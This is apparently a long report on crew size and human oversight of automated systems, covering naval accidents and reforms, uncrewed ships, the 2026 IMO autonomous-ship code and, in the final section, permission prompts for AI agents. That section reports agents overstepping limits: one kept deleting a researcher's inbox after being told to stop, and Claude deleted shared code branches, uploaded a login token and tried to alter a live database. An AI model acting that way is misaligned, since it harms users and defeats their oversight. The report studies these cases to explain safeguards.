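The McCain's crew did similar work two months later. Four people spent about half an hour cutting one trapped sailor out of a crushed bunk, and rescuers needed about an hour to free another. Of the 48 injured sailors, 43 kept helping to save the ship. A crew with nobody to spare would have had to choose between freeing trapped sailors and fighting the flooding.

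### The Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad

Norway's frigate Helge Ingstad sank even though it had more people than its planned crew required. Early on November 8, 2018, it hit the loaded tanker Sola TS near an oil terminal north of Bergen. The bridge team had mistaken the tanker's lights for a stationary object close to shore.

Seven people were on the bridge, two of them trainees. The Accident Investigation Board Norway reported in 2019 that training two people at once had left the team less able to follow the traffic. It also found that the navy was short of qualified navigators. The navy had therefore cleared officers to take charge of a watch sooner, with less experience than their predecessors. As on the McCain, the bridge looked well staffed despite the shortage.

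The collision opened three watertight compartments, and the frigate ran aground about ten minutes later. According to the board's preliminary report from that same month, the crew rated the ship's stability as poor with three compartments flooded, but thought the ship could stay afloat. If a fourth flooded, they would consider the ship lost. They then found water rising quickly in the gear room. It was coming from the flooded generator room through the hollow propeller shafts, and spreading to the engine rooms through the seals where the shafts passed through the walls.

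The crew decided to prepare for evacuation. All 137 people got off with only minor injuries. The frigate sank almost completely over the following days.

The board, by then renamed the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority, concluded in its second report in 2021 that the crew had not had enough training for such a complicated emergency. They left the frigate without shutting all the doors and hatches that would have limited the flooding. The investigators calculated that it would not have sunk if the crew had shut them.

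The 137 people aboard exceeded the lean crew of about 120 for which Norway had designed its frigates, and shutting doors and hatches takes far fewer people than pumping out an engine room. A shortage of people therefore seems a poor explanation for the loss. Lean crewing could still have contributed, because it gives each person more jobs to learn and less time to practice rare ones, such as closing up a ship before abandoning it.

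The crew had reasons to leave that are easy to discount in hindsight. They were in the dark on a grounded ship, water was coming in where the design was supposed to keep it out, and under the rule they had been given, the ship was lost. People might have died if they had stayed. Sealing the ship on the way out was a less dangerous way to try to save it, and crews can rehearse doing so.

### USS Bonhomme Richard burns at the pier

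The amphibious assault ship USS Bonhomme Richard caught fire at its pier in San Diego on the morning of Sunday, July 12, 2020, late in a long period of maintenance. Only the duty section was aboard, a small fraction of the crew of about 1,000.

The Navy's command investigation, published in October 2021, found that a sailor had seen a white haze near the vehicle storage area where the fire began, but did not smell smoke and did not report it. The crew were slow to sound the alarm and even slower to reach the fire. In 14 drills in a row, they had failed to get water or foam onto a simulated fire within the required time.

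Because of the maintenance work, 87 percent of the ship's fire stations were inactive. The ship also had a built-in foam system that a sailor could start by pushing a button. Poor upkeep had left the system only partly ready, and nobody tried to use it. None of the crew members investigators interviewed had considered using it or knew where the button was and what it did.

The fire burned for more than four days. Navy officials estimated that repairs would cost about $3 billion and decided to scrap the ship. The investigators attributed the fire to arson, although a court-martial later acquitted the sailor the Navy had charged. The investigators concluded that the Navy lost the ship because it could not put the fire out, regardless of who started it.

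A larger duty section might have found the fire sooner and searched more of the ship. But civilian firefighters and hundreds of sailors from other ships eventually joined the fight and could not save the ship. By then, the early minutes when a few people with foam could have done the most had passed, and the base's firefighters did not know the ship well. An untested emergency system gave the crew little protection, much like the McCain's override button.

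### Which failures more people could have prevented

Oversight failed at different steps in the five accidents. The last column is a judgment based on the investigators' findings, because nobody can rerun an accident with a larger crew.

| Ship | Where oversight failed | Would more people have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| McCain | Understanding: the crew misread which station was steering | Only people who knew the console, such as the team due at 6 a.m. |
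| Manawanui | Understanding: the crew did not realize that the autopilot was on | Probably not, since extra officers took ten minutes to find it |
| Fitzgerald | Noticing and understanding the traffic; the repair mostly succeeded | Perhaps a lookout on the right; the large crew saved the ship |
| Helge Ingstad | Understanding the tanker's lights, then repairing the damage | More experienced navigators might have; more hands probably not |
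| Bonhomme Richard | Noticing, acting in time and repairing | Possibly in the first minutes, with training and working equipment |

Extra people helped most with physical work that had to happen in many places at once, and least when everyone on the bridge had the same wrong explanation of what was happening. The cheaper remedies for that problem were a display that clearly showed which station had control, a safeguard against taking control by accident, and practice in the first step of the emergency procedure.

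A ship therefore needs enough people to run it and enough to contain damage, and automation may reduce only the number needed to run it. Suppose running an automated ship takes 5 people at a time, or 15 across three shifts, and fighting a serious flood takes 60. The ship then needs a crew of 60. Automating one more station cuts the 15 to 12, but the ship still needs 60 people for the flood. To go below 60 safely, the designers would have to make the flood easier to contain, for example with more watertight barriers, remotely operated valves and pumps that work without main power.

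## What the Navy corrected after 2017, and what remains short

The reviews of the 2017 accidents produced hundreds of recommendations for the Navy's ship engineers alone. The main corrections across the Navy addressed confusing controls, poor ship handling, tired crews and a shortage of sailors. The Navy has carried out many of these corrections but has measured the effects of only a few. Measurements such as hours slept or simulator scores are needed to show that crews became better at catching failures, because a new rule or course shows only that the Navy acted.

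### Physical throttles and steering modes

In August 2019, the Navy announced that it would put physical throttles back on destroyers that had touch-screen ones. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who was in charge of ship programs, said this was probably the most common request when the Navy surveyed its crews (USNI News, *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls*, 2019). The Navy had no specification for bridge design, so shipbuilders had decided much of it themselves. Galinis thought the resulting controls were far too complex.

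Because a sailor can see and feel a lever's position, levers would probably have made it easier to notice that only one of the McCain's propellers was slowing down. They do less to prevent the unintended transfer of steering that began the accident. Task & Purpose reported that the levers would complement the touch screens, so a sailor can presumably still transfer steering to another station by mistake.

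The computer-assisted steering modes guard against that mistake, so the NTSB recommended permanent guidance that these destroyers use one of them except in an emergency. Guidance alone may not be enough, because the McCain's captain and others had chosen backup manual mode despite the guidance at the time.

The Navy also tried to teach crews how control moves between stations. The Naval Safety Command published a lesson on real and perceived steering failures, using the McCain as an example, and urged sailors who stand bridge watches to read the 2017 review. But a crew that has read about the problem may still not recognize it within three minutes, and needs to practice the response.

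Engineers were also trying to make the screens more alike, but only within each class of ship, so that a sailor who moved to another ship of the same class would find the heading in the same place. This would not have helped two of the sailors on the McCain's bridge, who had come from a cruiser with a different console.

The Navy planned to install the first throttles in the summer of 2020. In May 2023, almost six years after the collisions, sailors from the Fitzgerald practiced on the new bridge system in a Philadelphia laboratory because their own ship did not have it yet (Sullivan, 2023, *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit*). Still, they learned the controls before having to use them at sea, unlike many of the people on the McCain's bridge.

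The case for the throttles rests on sailors' preferences and on how the McCain accident happened. A direct test would stage an apparent loss of steering and time how long crews take to recover at the old and new consoles.

### Three times as much ship-driving training

In late 2010, the Navy stopped training new officers by computer disc. After the 2017 collisions, it greatly expanded classroom and simulator training. GAO's 2019 audit of officer training lists the ship-driving hours required in an officer's first assignments.

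| | Hours required |
|---|---|
| Before the 2017 collisions | 174 |
| Early 2019 | 203 |
| From June 2019 | 361 |
| Planned for 2021 | 535 |

The Navy expected to spend about $467 million on the training program through fiscal year 2025, including simulator centers in San Diego and Norfolk. Both centers now exist, according to *A new era of maritime excellence* (Goulette, 2026). The Navy modeled the program on its training for the Littoral Combat Ship, whose rotating crews had little time to practice at sea. It said officers from those ships often handled a ship better than other officers.

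In early 2018, the Navy tested 164 officers who had recently qualified as officer of the deck. Each drove a simulated ship while inspectors from outside the officer's chain of command watched. The inspectors had no concerns about 27 of them (16 percent), some concerns about 108 (66 percent) and significant concerns about 29 (18 percent). Officials at the Navy's school for these officers said those 29 probably should not have qualified because, among other problems, they had broken fundamental rules of ship driving.

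Vice Admiral Richard Brown, who commanded the surface force in the Pacific, told The Washington Times (2018) that the Navy had deliberately tested its least experienced officers and got the results it expected. Brown also said the results did not show whether an officer was safe or unsafe, and one simulator exercise cannot settle that. Inexperience explains the low scores, but they are just as worrying because the Navy had already qualified these officers to take charge of a watch.

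Captains had no common standard for granting the qualification. In one of GAO's group discussions, officers said they had qualified without ever standing a watch at sea. The Navy gave captains standard criteria in December 2019.

### Did the training make officers better?

Cunha and Salazar (2020), in *Measurement and Analysis of Officer of the Deck Competency*, found that the scores of 66 officers the Navy tested in 2019 had almost the same distribution as the 2018 scores. GAO reported a similar result for 38 officers tested by July 2019, a group that may overlap with the 66. But those 38 had taken their first course before the Navy changed it, so their scores are a second measurement of the old training and not evidence that the new training failed.

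The samples are also small enough that the Navy could have made a modest improvement without detecting it. If 16 percent of all new officers would pass without concerns, the share in a random sample of 66 would usually fall anywhere from about 8 to 25 percent.

The most direct evidence for the new training comes from 18 students who took a pilot version of the four-week course. None had experience at sea, but some did better on the same test than qualified officers who had spent more than a year at sea. This is encouraging, but the students had just practiced in simulators and were tested in one. The test did not measure how much they would remember after months on a ship.

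The value of practice at sea is also uncertain. Cunha and Dearth (2019) reported in *Measurement and Analysis of Officer of the Deck Competency* that officers with more days on the bridge and more experience of difficult maneuvers scored higher in the 2018 results. Cunha and Salazar found no such relationship a year later, although officers who knew more about seamanship and the rules of navigation still did better. The officers' median experience was 200 hours on watch, but one in twenty had 18 hours or fewer and one in twenty had at least 855. Most had not stood a watch in the previous 90 days, which is long enough for the loss of skill that Bainbridge described to matter.

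Junior officers get little practice partly because the Navy assigns more of them to ships than the work requires, so that enough will be available for senior posts later. A ship can therefore be short of enlisted sailors while its junior officers compete for time on the bridge. Seapower's *Navy Admirals* reported that the Navy lengthened first tours at sea after the collisions. The Navy also stopped sending new officers to ships in long maintenance periods. GAO warned that these changes might worsen the competition because they left fewer ships for new officers to join, according to *Navy's Century-Old SWO Career Path Needs Big Changes, Government Watchdog Says* (2021).

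A fair test of the new training would be to give the 2018 exercise to officers who had taken the longer courses and then finished a first tour at sea. GAO calculated that the first graduates of the full six-week course would reach that point around March 2024. But according to a later GAO update, the Navy ended its fleetwide tests after a second round in 2020 and replaced them with ten checks spread over an officer's career. All ten were in place by March 2022. U.S. Pacific Fleet says one is part of a three-week course that officers take between their first two tours. GAO had cautioned that a test at the end of such a course partly measures what officers have just learned, so it is a poorer guide to how well they drove ships at sea.

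Some of the checks have affected officers' careers. Officers used to be able to retake the ship-handling test for command as often as they needed. In 2018 the Navy limited them to three attempts, and 5 of the 256 officers it assessed that year lost their chance to advance.

Officers must also log their time on watch and in simulators. Some left the first logbooks blank, but by February 2024 the Navy had compared the logs of more than 1,400 officers with their scores on the career checks. This sample is much larger than those in the earlier studies and could show which kinds of practice help. Senior officials told GAO it might take 16 years or more to learn whether the new training had produced captains who drive ships better.

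### Better watch schedules, but little more than five hours of sleep

The Navy had no program for managing fatigue aboard ship when the McCain and the Fitzgerald collided with other ships, although the marine industry had well-established standards, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S. McCain Collision*. In November 2017, the Navy set guidelines for sleep and working hours and told its ships to adopt watch schedules matched to the body clock, with sailors working and sleeping at the same times each day. The most common schedule became three hours on watch and nine off.

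In 2020, GAO surveyed officers who had recently been to sea and had stood watch in charge of the bridge, the combat systems or the engines. Its estimates are based on 143 officers and have a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points.

| Guideline | Officers whose ships did not meet it |
|---|---|
| Watch schedule matched to the body clock | Just over 10% |
| At least 7 hours of sleep a day | 86% |
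| Workday of no more than 12 hours | 88% |
| No more than 8 hours of continuous work | 82% |

Sixty-seven percent slept five hours or less, about as little rest as the McCain's watch team averaged before its collision. The Navy's own survey that year drew more than 10,000 responses, from enlisted sailors as well as officers, who averaged 5.4 hours of sleep. The Navy's sample was not random, but the two surveys agree closely.

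Sailors in the Navy's survey spent 69 percent of their waking time on work, which comes to

(24 − 5.4) × 0.69 = 12.8 hours a day.

If they slept 7.5 hours and did the same work, they would have only 3.7 hours left for meals, washing and everything else. The schedule was supposed to leave a regular block of time for sleep, but maintenance, meetings and drills used it up. The Navy's 2017 review had predicted that new watch schedules would not be enough unless ships also controlled the workload.

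The schedules may still have helped. The Navy was not systematically collecting data on fatigue when GAO began its audit in 2019, so sleep could have improved from an even lower level. Regular hours may also make the same amount of sleep more restful. But the surveys show that ships could follow the most visible part of the policy while missing its main goal.

In December 2020, the Navy raised the minimum to 7.5 hours of sleep and made the guidelines mandatory, but dropped the eight-hour limit on continuous work. According to GAO, the Navy has since carried out four of the eight recommendations from this audit, those on collecting fatigue data, tracking crew sizes, setting crew targets and forecasting personnel needs. The recommendation to remove the causes of poor sleep is still open. In a 2022 survey, sailors named workload and uncomfortable mattresses as the two main causes, and the Navy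 expects to finish developing new mattresses by September 2028.

The Navy has also tested devices that record sailors' sleep and help officers plan watches. A captain could use them before a difficult passage to identify who is too tired to steer. Officials said the trials were promising but lacked dedicated money to expand. As of January 2026, the Navy expected to have a plan by September 2027 for funding and introducing such a system.

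### A better count of the work, and a wider gap

In November 2018, the Navy completed a study of how sailors spend all 168 hours of the week at sea. According to GAO, the Navy changed its standard workweek in January 2019 to allow more time for training and for duties that interrupt a sailor's main job. It also began requiring analysts to count work in port. The number of sailors required rose by 32 (about 10 percent) on Arleigh Burke destroyers, 27 (7 percent) on cruisers and 23 (6 percent) on San Antonio-class amphibious ships.

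These changes corrected much of the method that had lowered crew requirements during optimal manning, but they did not themselves add sailors to ships. Officials said it could take two or three years to get new positions into the budget, and the Navy then had to recruit and train people for them. In August 2020, the average destroyer had 48 fewer enlisted sailors than it required. If all 32 of the added positions were enlisted, the old method would have shown a shortage of only 16, and the other two-thirds of the shortage would come from work the Navy had previously failed to count.

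The surface fleet's crew shortage grew from 8 percent in October 2016 to 15 percent in September 2020, partly because of better counting. The larger figure is still the better guide to whether a crew can do its work.

Three years later, in November 2023, the Navy's carriers, surface ships and attack submarines still had 16 percent fewer enlisted sailors than they required (70,705 of 84,379), according to GAO's September 2024 audit. The Navy could not easily make up the difference from elsewhere, because in January 2024 it had about 277,000 enlisted sailors, nearly 25,000 below its target, and almost 47,000 of them had limits on whether they could deploy.

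Even fewer sailors are available on a given day. GAO found that about 83 percent of the sailors assigned to the carrier USS George H.W. Bush reported for work on one weekday in port. With the same attendance, a ship that had 84 percent of its required sailors assigned would have about 70 percent of the required number on hand. Attendance is probably better at sea, but fires also start in port, as one did on the Bonhomme Richard. The Navy's personnel offices did not know how many assigned sailors were available each day, and the fleet command did not require ships to report the number.

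### Repairs the crews cannot keep up with

GAO also surveyed the executive officers, who are second in command, of 232 ships and submarines, and 91 percent responded. Sixty-three percent said the number of sailors assigned made repairs at sea moderately to extremely difficult, and 43 percent said the same of routine maintenance at sea. Executive officers have reason to want larger crews, but the response rate was too high for the result to come from only the most dissatisfied officers.

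Adding sailors would not solve the problem by itself. Seventy-five percent of the executive officers said repairs were difficult for sailors who had only the available classroom training, and 73 percent said a lack of spare parts made maintenance difficult. On 19 of the 25 ships GAO visited, the rank and skills of sailors in the engineering department fit their positions less well than the average for the ship.

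The total backlog of maintenance jobs for sailors fell during fiscal year 2023, but the backlog of jobs serious enough to limit a ship's missions grew by about 8 percent. These figures count jobs, regardless of how long each takes. The Navy was also postponing larger repairs. GAO's *Navy Surface Ships* (2025) put the cost of postponed maintenance on surface ships at $2.3 billion, up from $1.7 billion in 2021. Officials in 7 of the 16 Navy offices that GAO consulted said they lacked enough trained people to maintain their ships.

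In 2024, GAO made seven recommendations about maintenance by sailors, including one that the Navy report how many assigned sailors are available for duty. GAO still listed all seven as open in April 2026, meaning it had not confirmed that the Navy had carried them out, though work on some may have begun.

### Why accident counts cannot settle the question

Serious accidents continued after the reforms. CIMSEC's *SWO Specialization* (2026), an opinion article on the careers of surface warfare officers, cites the grounding of the destroyer USS Howard in 2023 and a friendly fire incident in a carrier strike group in 2024 as evidence that the surface force still lacks proficiency. Two incidents are weak evidence of that, because they do not show whether accidents became more or less common after the reforms.

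Even with a complete count of accidents, the Navy would need years to tell whether new training had reduced them. Suppose a fleet averages one serious collision or grounding a year, and the training cuts that rate in half. Over eight years, the fleet would average four accidents instead of eight. But even if the training had no effect, there would be about a 10 percent chance of four or fewer. The Navy can learn much sooner from measures it can take on every ship, such as how long sailors sleep, how quickly a crew recovers from a staged steering failure, and how many urgent repairs are overdue.

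## Ships that run with few people or none

Merchant ships have sailed with small crews for half a century. The tanker that hit the McCain had 24 people aboard, which is typical for a large cargo ship, and many such ships leave the engine room unattended all night. The US Navy now wants vessels that sail for weeks or months with nobody aboard.

### How engineers came to sleep through the night

Ship's engineers used to stand watch beside the engines around the clock. From the 1960s, shipowners installed remote controls and alarms so engineers could do maintenance by day and sleep at night. In 1971, the UN's shipping agency, now the International Maritime Organization (IMO), adopted safety measures for unattended engine rooms. Binding rules took effect in September 1984 under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). By then, American guidance from 1969 no longer suited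 many ships because it dealt mainly with steam plants, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Navigation and Vessel Inspection Circular No. 6-84* (1984).

An engineer beside the machinery can hear a failing pump, smell hot oil or feel that a bearing is too warm. Under IMO's *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971), alarms and automatic controls have to make up for the loss of those senses.

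Suppose the main engine starts losing oil pressure at 3 a.m. An alarm sounds on the bridge, in the engine control room and in the engineers' living quarters. The officer on the bridge can see whether an engineer has accepted the alarm and is dealing with the fault. Under New Zealand's *Maritime Safety Regulations* (NZ Gazette, 1989), the warning light also stays on until someone has corrected the fault. If the oil supply fails, the system stops the engine automatically. The bridge has an override because keeping the ship from running aground may matter more than saving its engine.

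Other measures keep the ship under control until someone arrives. If the running generator fails, a standby generator starts and connects itself. If the remote engine control fails, the engine keeps its last speed and direction until an engineer takes over locally. Fire detectors monitor themselves for faults and switch to emergency power, and someone has to test them with smoke or flame at different engine and ventilation settings. Where bilge pumps start automatically, a signal must indicate when they run more often than expected. Otherwise the pumps could hide a growing leak, just as Bainbridge described controllers hiding a fault by compensating for it.

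Some of these measures address failures that the US Navy had more than forty years later. The Fort Worth's diesels kept running while the gears had no oil, and the screens hid most of the alarms. IMO's recommendation calls for an automatic shutdown when essential machinery loses its oil, and for alarms that still show a new fault after someone has acknowledged an earlier one. On the McCain, sailors at one station could accidentally take the steering from another. The recommendation lets only the engine room transfer engine control between itself and the bridge, and calls for every station to show which one is in control.

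Engineers also check the plant before they leave it. The checklist in the International Chamber of Shipping's *Engine Room Procedures Guide* includes confirming that the emergency generator is set to start automatically, that nobody has disabled an alarm without the chief engineer's permission, and that the fire detectors work. The engineers then tell the bridge and lock the doors. Classification societies, private organizations that inspect ships against technical standards, also check the equipment. DNV, one of the largest, explains its annual survey in *Unattended machinery spaces*. The survey is based on a SOLAS rule that requires the ship to be as safe as one with engineers on watch.

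Automation has removed the night watch, but the engineers are still aboard because the ship needs their skills and labor when something breaks. The IMO recommends that governments make sure a ship carries enough people to maintain the machinery and to go back to standing watches if an essential alarm or control fails.

This arrangement avoids much of the vigilance problem, since nobody has to watch gauges that almost never change. An alarm alerts the engineer, who works on the machinery every day and diagnoses and repairs the fault. But the arrangement depends on good alarms, and engineers are not satisfied with the ones they have. Riviera, a maritime trade publication, reports that a professional institute for marine engineers has urged IMO to write a separate standard for engine-room alarms. IMO was considering putting them under its standard for the bridge, where people do different work.

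### An alarm to check that the officer is awake

Ordinary ships still need someone on the bridge, so regulators added an alarm to monitor that person. SOLAS has required the alarm on new cargo ships of 150 gross tonnage or more since July 2011, and older ships had to add it over the following years. The crew must keep it on whenever the ship is under way at sea.

A timer runs for 3 to 12 minutes, and the officer on watch resets it, usually by pressing a button. If the officer doesn't reset it in time, a light flashes. After 15 seconds an alarm sounds on the bridge, and after another 15 seconds it sounds in the cabin of the captain or a backup officer. If no one has responded after about 90 seconds, it sounds where other crew members can hear it.

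At the longest setting, the officer could be asleep for 12½ minutes before the captain hears an alarm, and a ship traveling at 12 knots covers 2.5 nautical miles in that time. That is acceptable in open water but not in a crowded strait. Pressing the button also shows only that the officer is awake, not that the officer has seen the ship ahead.

The small cargo ship Danio had such an alarm when it ran aground off northeast England in March 2013. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch found that the officer on watch was alone on the bridge and had fallen asleep, and that nobody had switched the alarm on.

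The Danio's captain and chief officer alternated six-hour watches. International rules require at least 77 hours of rest a week, which leaves at most 91 hours for work.

| | Two watch officers | Three watch officers |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on watch per officer each week | 84 | 56 |
| Hours left for all other work | 7 | 35 |

In those seven hours, each of the two officers has to fit in paperwork, safety checks, and loading and unloading cargo. Small coastal ships may enter port every day or two, so officers can easily end up breaking the rest rules or falsifying their records. Even if they keep to the rules, they never have more than six hours to eat, wash and sleep.

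In a 2004 study of 66 accidents, the same British agency found that a third of the groundings involved a tired officer alone on the bridge at night. It blamed the practice of having the captain and one other officer stand all the watches. Because the study covered only ships that had accidents, it cannot show how much more dangerous ships with two watch officers were than ships with three. In 2012, a European research project called Project Horizon compared watch schedules more directly. It put 90 officers through week-long simulated voyages and found that working six hours on and six off made them sleepier than working four on and eight off.

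The engine room and the bridge therefore call for different judgments about crew size. Merchant ships have successfully automated engine-room watches because the remaining work fits into a normal day. A ship with two watch officers has a small crew but still has much of the work to do.

### Why a destroyer carries more than ten times as many people

Most of the difference between the McCain's crew of 280 and the tanker's 24 comes from what the ships are for. A tanker follows a planned route and delivers its cargo, while a destroyer must also search for submarines, track aircraft, operate weapons and handle helicopters, sometimes all at once. The McCain kept 14 people on the bridge, which takes 42 people in three shifts, nearly twice the tanker's whole crew.

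Backup machinery only partly explains how tankers run with small crews. Standby generators and pumps let a tanker's engineers sleep, but a typical tanker has only one main engine and one propeller. The McCain had four gas turbines and two propellers, which gave it more ways to keep moving after a failure but also more machinery to maintain.

A tanker's crew can leave major repairs to a shipyard and the company's technicians. The Littoral Combat Ship's planners tried the same approach, but its equipment broke down far more often, and they also expected it to fight. A merchant crew may abandon ship if it cannot control a fire, but a warship's crew has to keep the damaged ship afloat and go on fighting, which takes large repair teams like those that saved the Fitzgerald. The merchant record is therefore good evidence that a small crew can run a ship, but poor evidence that a small crew is enough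 for a warship.

### Thirty days without a mechanic

When nobody is aboard, even a clogged filter can end a voyage. In the National Defense Authorization Act for 2021, Congress therefore required the Navy to run the engines for its planned large uncrewed vessel for 720 hours (30 days) before the program could enter formal development. Nobody could touch the equipment during the run, even for routine maintenance. The first generator passed in December 2023. Wilson reports in *Navy completes congressionally mandated USV engine testing on six systems* (2024) that six engine systems had passed a year later, and NAVSEA confirms in *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program* (2024) that the sixth was the last.

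These results are useful but limited. According to Defense Advancement's *FMD to Test High-Speed Engine for US Navy's LUSV Platform*, the manufacturer of one engine had to pass the test on land, where there are no waves and less salt. One successful month also says little about a longer voyage. Suppose a plant has a 90 percent chance of running for 30 days without a breakdown, and that the risk stays the same over time. Its chance of running for a year is then

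0.9^(365/30) = 0.28,

or about 28 percent. Wear would probably make the true figure lower.

Congress later changed when the test takes place. TWZ's *Crew Optional Designs Could Be Barred By Law* describes the compromise text of the 2026 defense bill, released shortly before the bill became law in December 2025. The text requires any contract to design or build medium or large uncrewed vessels to include a 720-hour demonstration without maintenance, and the Navy cannot accept a vessel until the demonstration succeeds. According to a House committee summary in Seapower, the change was meant to widen industry participation. It also lets the Navy commit money before it knows whether the machinery works.

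The most ambitious trial so far involves the USX-1 Defiant, a 180-foot ship that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, designed to spend up to a year at sea with nobody aboard. DARPA had planned to begin a months-long demonstration in spring 2025, but the ship didn't leave Washington State until that September. According to *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, DARPA's public log of the trial, the ship sailed more than 1,100 nautical miles to California in five days. With nobody aboard Defiant, a crew on another vessel then practiced refueling it, using water instead of fuel. Defiant then sailed another 1,000 miles.

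Engineers spent the winter on changes meant to improve Defiant's reliability. In March 2026 the ship was going through acceptance trials of new navigation and machinery software, and as of late November the log had no later entry. Defiant has shown that an uncrewed ship can cross open ocean, enter harbor and take on fuel. DARPA calls going months without a mechanic "the new hardest problem," and there is no public evidence that Defiant can do it.

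Smaller vessels have failed more dramatically. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a Navy drone boat had stalled during a test off California and that another had run into it and jumped over its deck. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters traced the accidents to software failures combined with human error. They happened during tests, which are meant to find such faults, but they show that an uncrewed boat can still endanger people nearby.

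### The 2026 code for autonomous ships

In May 2026, IMO adopted its first safety code for autonomous cargo ships. It covers ships that run some functions by themselves or from a control center ashore, with or without people aboard. It does not cover warships. The code took effect on July 1, 2026, as a voluntary standard. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), governments will gain experience with the code, and IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030. That version would take effect in January 2032.

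Every ship must have a human master, who may work ashore if nobody is aboard. The full text of the rules, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), requires that operators be able to understand what the system reports, check its decisions and override it. The override must be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system it controls. Only one place may control the ship at a time, and the displays ashore and aboard must both show which one.

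The designers must also define a fallback state that the ship enters if it can no longer operate within its limits, for example because it has lost contact with the shore. The ship might stop, anchor or hold its position. Stopping is not always safe, as the stalled drone boat showed, so the code calls for more than one independent fallback where the risks require it. The crew or operators must be able to test the fallback response in advance.

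The code is much less specific about how many people are enough. It calls for watch duties that keep operators attentive and "ample time" to take over, but doesn't specify how many minutes. A control center may run several ships. Each ship needs its own document stating the minimum staff, and adding a second ship may require the government to review its approval of the center. The code sets no general limit on how many ships one operator can supervise. Omitting a limit makes sense while there is little experience, but a company could formally comply with the code while its operator watches too many screens.

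The code devotes only a page to maintenance. It calls for qualified people, aboard or ashore, who can find the cause of a fault and correct it. An engineer ashore can restart a computer or switch to a standby pump but cannot replace a cracked pipe.

### Whether to stop building crewed ships

Some defense officials think the Navy is moving too slowly. In September 2026, Matthew Shortal, a leader of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, told a commission on the Navy's future that "we need to start killing manned programs." He cited a split of 96 percent manned to 4 percent unmanned and doubted that a few billion dollars more would change it (Seck, 2026, *Navy must 'start killing manned programs,' defense official says*).

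Uncrewed vessels need no bunks, kitchens or passageways, so shipyards can build them more cheaply and in greater numbers. A commander can send one into danger without risking a crew. If one breaks down, the loss may also be tolerable, whereas a breakdown on a destroyer would be an emergency.

The main objection to these ships is that someone still has to fix them. Wirtz makes a related case for crewed ships in *The Surface Navy in an AI World* (2026), proposing a frigate whose crew would work alongside uncrewed vessels, use their judgment and act on the spot. Wirtz observes that AI is replacing junior programmers but not electricians. The comparison suits ships because much of what a crew does in an emergency is physical. But a frigate's crew could repair a nearby uncrewed vessel only if they could reach and board it, and Defiant's designers left out everything that would make boarding easy.

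Communication is another weakness, because a supervisor ashore cannot oversee a vessel whose signals an enemy is jamming. A June 2026 House bill would require the Navy to certify that the drone boats it buys can work without reliable communications or satellite positioning, according to Defense One (2026). Such a vessel is more useful in war, but while its communications are down, nobody is overseeing it, and its safety depends on the limits that people set before it left.

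The case for uncrewed vessels is strongest for short missions in places where a breakdown would harm nobody. The trials so far do not justify canceling crewed ships that must operate for months or survive damage without outside help.

### When few people are enough, and when they are not

A small crew can rely on machinery that protects itself only if the protection does not endanger the ship. In March 2019, the cruise ship Viking Sky lost all power in a storm off Norway with more than 1,300 people aboard. Nobody had kept enough lubricating oil in the tanks for a storm, so the ship's rolling interrupted the supply and the engines shut down, as designed, to prevent damage. The ship came within about its own length of running aground before the crew restored enough power to move away.

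Backup machinery has to start automatically, and so does everything it depends on. The container ship Dali lost power twice as it left Baltimore in March 2024, then struck a bridge and killed six road workers. The NTSB traced the first blackout to a loose wire. The crew had been feeding fuel to the generators with a pump that did not restart automatically, and the lack of fuel pressure led to the second blackout. The crew had about four minutes between the first blackout and the collision.

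Having enough officers does not keep a ship safe if the work falls on one of them. The bulk carrier Shen Neng 1 had a crew of 23 when it ran aground on the Great Barrier Reef in April 2010. Australian investigators found that the chief mate, who was on watch, had slept only two and a half hours in the previous 38 hours, largely because of his work loading the cargo.

A ship can leave repairs until port only if it can stay safe in the meantime. In January 1993, seawater got into the fuel of the tanker Braer off Shetland and the engine stopped. The crew could not restart it, and less than seven hours later the tanker drifted onto the rocks and began to spill about 85,000 tonnes of oil. There were 34 people aboard, so having people on a ship does not guarantee a repair. An uncrewed ship in the same position would need a tug close enough to reach it in time and a way to take a towline with nobody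 on deck.

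## People approving AI agents' actions one at a time, 2023–2026

The 2026 code for autonomous ships requires that an operator be able to check the system's decisions and override it. The first AI agents nominally gave their users more control than that, because they did very little without the user's approval. Auto-GPT, a program from March 2023 that used a language model to work toward a goal step by step, waited for the user to type "y" before it ran each command. Claude Code, the coding agent that the AI company Anthropic released in 2025, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file.

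### How a permission prompt works

When an agent's model produces a command that needs permission, the software that would run it first shows the user a permission prompt. The user can allow the command once, allow all commands of that kind from then on, or refuse. After a refusal, the model can propose something else.

The software enforces the pause, so it does not depend on the model following instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who had only instructed an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox and continued after the researcher told it to stop.

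Early agents needed a check because they sometimes went further than their users wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. Claude, the model in Claude Code, deleted branches of shared code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. Users know what they asked for, so they seem well placed to catch such mistakes.

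Developers could turn off the approval prompts, but that left no protection. They could instead run the agent in an isolated environment, or sandbox, but they had to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and giving the agent internet access broke the isolation.

### How users moved toward automatic approval

A coding agent can produce dozens or hundreds of approval prompts in a day. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, quote a developer who objected that "every 10 seconds I have to click something." In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, an article from the makers of the coding tool Cursor, Gomes and McPeak write that people stop reading the prompts carefully after seeing enough of them. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue.

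Claude Code users approved 93 percent of permission prompts by Anthropic's earlier count, and 97 percent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone do not show carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If 1 command in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent.

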